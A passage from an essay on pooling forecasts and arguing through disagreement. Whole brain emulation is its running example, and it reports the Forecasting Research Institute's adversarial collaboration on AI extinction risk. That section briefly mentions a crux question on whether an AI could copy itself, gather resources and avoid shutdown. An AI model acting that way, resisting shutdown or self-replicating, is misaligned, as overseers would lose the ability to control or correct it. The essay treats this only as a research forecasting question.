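A's conditional median is 2050 and B's is 2150, so the average of their medians is 2100. The mixture's conditional median is much earlier, about 2063, because A thinks emulation is more likely to arrive, so if it does arrive, A's dates are more likely to be right. The mixture's unconditional median is about 2121. Reporting only "2100" would be decades off on either measure and would leave out the 35% chance of never.

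Averaging unconditional medians means leaving out experts like B, who has none, so the average date is too early. Keeping a separate probability for "never" avoids this.

The geometric mean can give poor results for dates. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that it emphasises the outcomes on which forecasters agree and is sensitive to probabilities near zero, while the plain average tends to preserve disagreement. In the example, A gives no chance to any date after 2150 and B gives those dates 20%. If we take the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each period and rescale the results to add up to 100%, those dates get no chance. "Never" rises to 52%, because it is the only outcome that both experts give at least 10%.

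A different problem with multiplying odds is that the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone who has no idea when Bob's birthday is. Alice tells her that it is either 8 April or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If the listener applies Upco to the question "Is it 8 April?", Alice's 50% counts as no evidence, and the listener stays at 1 in 365. If she applies it to all 365 days at once, she gets the right answer, 50%. Similarly, an expert who gives emulation a 50% chance by 2050 would seem to provide no evidence, even though that forecast would startle someone who had expected emulation to take centuries.

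### What two peaks of opinion mean

The surveyed neuroscientists' answers on decoding memories from a preserved brain had peaks near 10% and 75%, and a median of 41%. One natural explanation is that the two groups accept different hypotheses about the brain. On one, long-term memories lie in structures that survive preservation and that a scan can show. On the other, decoding them also requires something a preserved brain lacks, such as a record of its activity. If q is the probability of the first hypothesis, then

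P(decoding is possible) = q × 75% + (1 − q) × 10%.

A q of 48% gives 41%.

The 41% is a reasonable credence for an outsider who can't choose between the hypotheses, but it is neither group's view, and it doesn't describe a third kind of brain in which memories are partly readable. She should remember how she arrived at it, so that she expects good evidence to move her towards 75% or 10% and looks for experiments that distinguish the hypotheses. Otherwise, she may mistake it for the moderate opinion of a typical expert.

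The peaks may reflect two hypotheses, but respondents may instead have interpreted "decode" in two ways, in which case the 41% averages answers to different questions. To help tell which explanation is correct, researchers could ask people near each peak what the brain would have to be like for the other group to be right.

### How to choose a number

Suppose a reader needs a probability that someone will emulate a human brain by 2075. She could proceed as follows.

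1. **Put the forecasts in the same form.** Metaculus gives about 50%, if its forecast is unconditional, and the median neuroscientist gives 10%. Sandberg's model, combined with her own 60% chance that emulation is feasible in principle, gives about 32%.
2. **Merge sources that share evidence.** She counts the 173 people on Metaculus as one source and the neuroscientists as another. She doesn't add her own opinion as a fourth, because her 60% is already in the third figure.
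3. **Decide why the forecasts differ.** Most of the evidence is public, so she concludes that the forecasters have read it differently and takes the plain average, which is 31%.
4. **Try the other rules.** The geometric mean of the odds gives 27%, close enough that the choice between the two means hardly matters. Multiplying the odds gives 5%, lower than any of the three forecasts. That would be right only if the forecasters had independent evidence and had all started at even odds, which is very unlikely for a technology this speculative.
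5. **Change the weights.** Giving half the weight to the neuroscientists and a quarter to each of the others lowers the average to about 26%. Giving half to Metaculus raises it to about 36%. If she trusts one forecaster's judgment less, she can reduce that forecaster's weight here.
6. **Set aside a share for "never".** Her version of Sandberg's model gives 52%. The neuroscientists' median chance that emulation is possible even in theory was 62% at most, which leaves 38%. Halfway between is 45%. With 31% for arrival by 2075, that leaves 24% for later dates.
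7. **Write down the parts as well as the total.** If a new experiment raised her 60% to 80%, the model's figure would rise from 32% to about 43%, and her average from 31% to 34%. She would also have to ask whether the same experiment would change the minds of the neuroscientists and the people on Metaculus, whose figures date from before it.

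## How to argue with a forecaster who disagrees

Pooling combines the experts' numbers without explaining why they differ. Forecasters can find out why by talking to each other, although this may not bring their numbers much closer. The most thorough attempt so far was about the chance that AI will destroy humanity, not about whole brain emulation.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and eleven people who were much more worried, including AI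 safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions, mostly about events before 2030.

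Neither side changed its forecasts much. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did.

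The cruxes were weak too. Rosenberg and colleagues rated each one by how much its answer should change a forecast on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. In their example, a concerned participant with a forecast of 25% thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. At least half the participants in each group had a crux about this informative. The best shared crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

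Some of this was unavoidable, because the sceptics had to expect small changes whatever question the organisers chose. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because her forecast today would then have to be above 0.1%.

Scientists who run experiments together seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These figures are self-reported. The experiments also gave the scientists new data, while the people discussing AI had mainly arguments. Similarly, Scott Alexander noticed in *The Extinction Tournament* that superforecasters and experts in the institute's larger 2022 tournament agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed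 about things that had never happened.

Two forecasters who argue about whole brain emulation can reasonably hope to learn which claims they disagree about and which experiments would matter. They should not expect to agree by the end, because nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Fix the question

The AI project also shows why forecasters should agree on a question before they compare numbers.

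| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |

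The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming and nearly agreed that it might eventually do great harm. They disagreed mainly about how soon and how completely. Two people discussing emulation should likewise settle whether they mean a copy of a particular person, whether the emulation must be able to learn, and whether their dates assume that emulation will eventually work.

Forecasters can interpret even a precise question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people read a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" according to what they already believe. Someone who fears AI imagines it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines an event that meets the definition only on a technicality. "Someone will emulate a fly" has the same problem, as the argument over Eon's virtual fly showed. It helps if each forecaster describes the most likely way the answer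 could turn out to be yes.

### Separate one's own reading from other people's

An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reading of the evidence, before allowing for what others think. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, explains in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) why people should report it separately. He imagines that Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak, while Beatrice and Charlie are each 40% sure. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already averaged her view with Adam's, she will say 60%, and the average of the three answers rises to 60% because Adam's opinion has been counted one and a half times.

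The distortion can be much worse in a crowd. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated people who take turns guessing a cow's weight aloud, each mixing their own estimate with the average of the guesses so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly it approached the truth. The simulations are unpublished, but the effect is easy to check. If everyone after the first person gives the average 90% of the weight, the first guess still makes up about 66% of the average after 100 people, compared with 1% if nobody deferred.

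Someone deciding whether to pay for brain preservation needs an estimate that takes everybody's views into account. A forecaster can avoid confusion by giving both that estimate and one based only on their own view.

A forecaster should also say when she is relying on someone's reputation, even though people may then dismiss her forecast as an argument from authority. If she hides it, her opinion looks like independent evidence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, discloses his reliance in *Exploring Whole Brain Emulation* (2024). He thinks there is perhaps more than a 10% chance of emulation within a decade, but says he is "relying heavily on the reputations of the speakers" in the material he cites. One of his three sources is the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, so a reader who has already counted Dalrymple's opinion knows not to count all of McCluskey's as new.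 McCluskey also discloses that he hopes to upload his own mind and is looking into investing in an emulation company.

### Look for the real reason

People often argue about reasons that have little to do with why they disagree. Yudkowsky came to suspect this while debating Hanson about how AI and emulations would change the world. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on untested abstractions. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's economic model of a world with machine workers was also untested, and asked whether Hanson really rejected his conclusions for some other reason. He thought each of them would have to search for his own reasons, since neither could observe the other's thinking.

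A forecaster can test whether a reason matters to her forecast by imagining that it no longer applies. If she says emulation is far off because computers are too slow, she should ask how much her date would change if computers were already fast enough. If it would hardly change, computing power isn't a crux for her. She shouldn't leave this work to a chatbot, because *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that the cruxes language models named in advance had little to do with the points on which their forecasts later differed.

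Ben Pace, who writes about rationality, recommends exchanging models as well as conclusions. With a model, the listener can see how the conclusion would change if one part were wrong, then correct that part and keep the rest. But experts can't always explain what they know. A Go program can output the moves it considered, but not the thousands of games that trained it to prefer one of them. Similarly, a microscopist may feel strongly that a method won't work but no longer remember most of the failures that led her to think so. If pressed for a reason, she may invent a poor one, then abandon a sound intuition when the other person refutes that reason. She would do better to call her view an intuition and say what experience it comes from.

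### When to bring up bias

Pointing out that Hayworth campaigns for brain preservation doesn't address whether his claims are true, so the two sides should discuss the evidence first and turn to bias if they still can't explain the disagreement.

Even then, the critic has to show that she is less biased. Lewis proposes the question "How are you better?" and finds that most attempts to discredit experts fail it:

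- The experts may have a poor forecasting record, but the critic may have no better one.
- The bias may affect the critic just as much.
- A biased expert may still know enough to be right more often than an unbiased amateur.
- If one group of experts really is untrustworthy, another group may be better informed than the critic.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned participants had a strong motive to believe their own forecasts, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecasters, by contrast, would lose little by raising their forecasts to 2% or 3%. The reader admitted that superforecasters could be biased too. This charge of bias is fairer than most because it compares the two sides, and because the participants had already spent two months on the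 arguments.

### How far to defer to experts

Lewis thinks people should give their own opinion very little weight. Like Elga, he would give equally good judges equal weight, and he would give more weight to people who know more. An outsider who knew only that Adam and Beatrice were equally good judges would split the difference between them, and Lewis sees no reason for Adam to do anything else.

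He also argues that averaging cancels mistakes. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has a tenth of the typical error of one guess. Emulation forecasters share too much evidence for averaging to reduce their error that much.

Yudkowsky defends trusting one's own reasoning in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that experts can go wrong together when nobody in their field gains by correcting a mistake, and that an outsider who understands their incentives can sometimes spot this. Lewis replies that spotting a flaw in a field doesn't mean one can do better. His impression, which isn't based on a count, is that people with a reputation for being right against the experts beat chance but are still wrong more often than not.

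Someone who thinks she has evidence the experts lack can test how strong it is by publishing it. If it is as strong as she believes, some of the experts should change their minds. If none do, Lewis thinks she should usually conclude that the evidence was weaker than it looked. This is good advice when experts read outsiders' work, but they often don't.

Deciding who the experts are is a harder problem for Lewis. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. Emulation depends on microscopy, neuroscience, computing and perhaps AI, and no profession covers all four. Lewis suggests that people might judge for themselves which questions matter and defer to specialists on each. A reader could then ask microscopists about scanning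 costs and neuroscientists about how memories are stored. But she would still have to choose the questions herself, and if she left out one slow technology, her forecast could be decades too early.

Under Lewis's rule, people should have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. Neuroscientists disagree widely about emulation, so the rule doesn't require anyone to adopt 2125. Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to trust their dates less, because a neuroscientist gains almost nothing from an accurate forecast for the next century. An outsider gains just as little, so the argument gives her no reason to trust her own date more. She should keep her overall credence close to the pooled one and still argue for her independent impression. Lewis accepts that if everyone merely deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong.

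### When whole disciplines disagree

Hanson considers disagreements between entire fields in *When Disciplines Disagree*. One of his examples is *The Age of Em*, which applies standard economics to a world of emulated workers. Many futurists and technologists find it reasonable to assume that emulations will come first, while many economists find that assumption radical. People in other fields doubt that economics would apply to such a world. Hanson thinks people should feel most comfortable contradicting whole disciplines when at least one other discipline supports them.

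If a forecaster's field agrees with her, she isn't a lone crank, but that doesn't show that her field is the right one to trust. Fields that disagree tend to ignore each other, and Hanson says they pay more attention to their own most prestigious members than to people who are expert in both fields. For emulation, this suggests listening particularly to people who have both recorded living neurons and built models from scans.

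Hanson would prefer prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, because experts from every field would have to bet against the same price. A commenter objected that if people know almost nothing about a question, two separate markets on it might end up with quite different prices. Markets on human emulation would also take decades to resolve, so prediction markets work better for nearer milestones.

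### An exchange between 2064 and 2125

Suppose Nora expects human emulation in 2064 and Victor expects it in 2125. They begin by clarifying what their dates refer to. Nora took hers from Sandberg's model, so it is a conditional median and could refer to a generic brain. Victor's date is for a copy of one person and allows for the possibility that emulation never works. They agree to discuss the chance that, by the end of 2075, someone will have made a copy of a particular person that can form new memories and that the person's friends can't tell from the original.

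Nora thinks emulation has a 65% chance of ever arriving. Sandberg's model gives about a two-thirds chance that, if it does arrive, it will do so by 2075, so she calculates a 44% chance of emulation by that date. The new definition is more demanding, so she lowers this to 35%. Victor first says 8%, then explains that his own reading gives 10% and that he went lower because his colleagues are pessimistic. Nora has read the survey of those colleagues, so she asks him to use the 10%. She admits in turn that she can't check the forecasts of scanning costs herself and trusts the microscopists who made them.

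Victor and Nora then each summarise the other's case until the other is satisfied. Victor says his main reason is that computers are too slow. Nora asks what his forecast would be if affordable computers were certain to be fast enough by 2060, and he realises that he would raise it only to 11%. They try two other claims and write down how each would affect their forecasts for 2075.

| Claim | Nora's credence in the claim | Her forecast if true / if false | Victor's credence in the claim | His forecast if true / if false |
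|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of dead tissue is enough to work out how neurons behave | 70% | 48% / 5% | 20% | 36% / 4% |
| AI makes laboratory neuroscience five times as fast by 2050 | 60% | 42% / 25% | 30% | 13% / 9% |
| Fast enough computers are affordable by 2060 | 95% | 36% / 18% | 60% | 11% / 9% |

The claim about scans is the main crux. If Nora and Victor knew whether it was true, their forecasts would be 12 points apart or only 1, depending on the answer, instead of 25. Progress in AI affects Nora's forecast a good deal and Victor's less, and if the claim about AI turned out to be true, the gap would grow to 29 points. Computing power, which Victor brought up, is a crux for Nora but hardly for him.

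Nora and Victor can't settle the question about scans directly, so they look for an experiment. They ask whether, by the end of 2032, a team will record a living fly's brain, scan it, and build a model from the scan alone that predicts how 100 randomly chosen neurons behaved, with an average correlation of at least 0.7 between prediction and recording. Both think this has a 50% chance if scans are enough and a 10% chance if they aren't. Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that scans are enough, so she gives the result 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. Victor thinks there is a 20% chance, so he gives it 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%.

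| | Nora's forecast for 2075 | Victor's forecast for 2075 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| If the experiment succeeds | 45% | 22% | 23 points |
| If it fails or nobody does it | 29% | 8% | 21 points |

On average the result would close about 12% of the gap. That is better than the best crux in the AI project, but Nora and Victor will probably still disagree in 2033.

Nora and Victor bet on the fly emulation rather than on one of the markets McCluskey lists, such as whether a human emulation will run in real time before the end of 2038. Both think that so unlikely that a "no" would teach them almost nothing. Nora puts up $28 and Victor $72, and the winner takes all $100. By her own credence, Nora expects to gain 0.38 × $72 − 0.62 × $28, or $10. By his, Victor expects to gain 0.82 × $28 − 0.18 × $72, also $10. If they met the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, each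 would treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence, and they would never agree to the bet. They check once more that neither has evidence the other hasn't heard, choose a judge who works with neither of them, and write down the forecasts they have promised to hold after each result.
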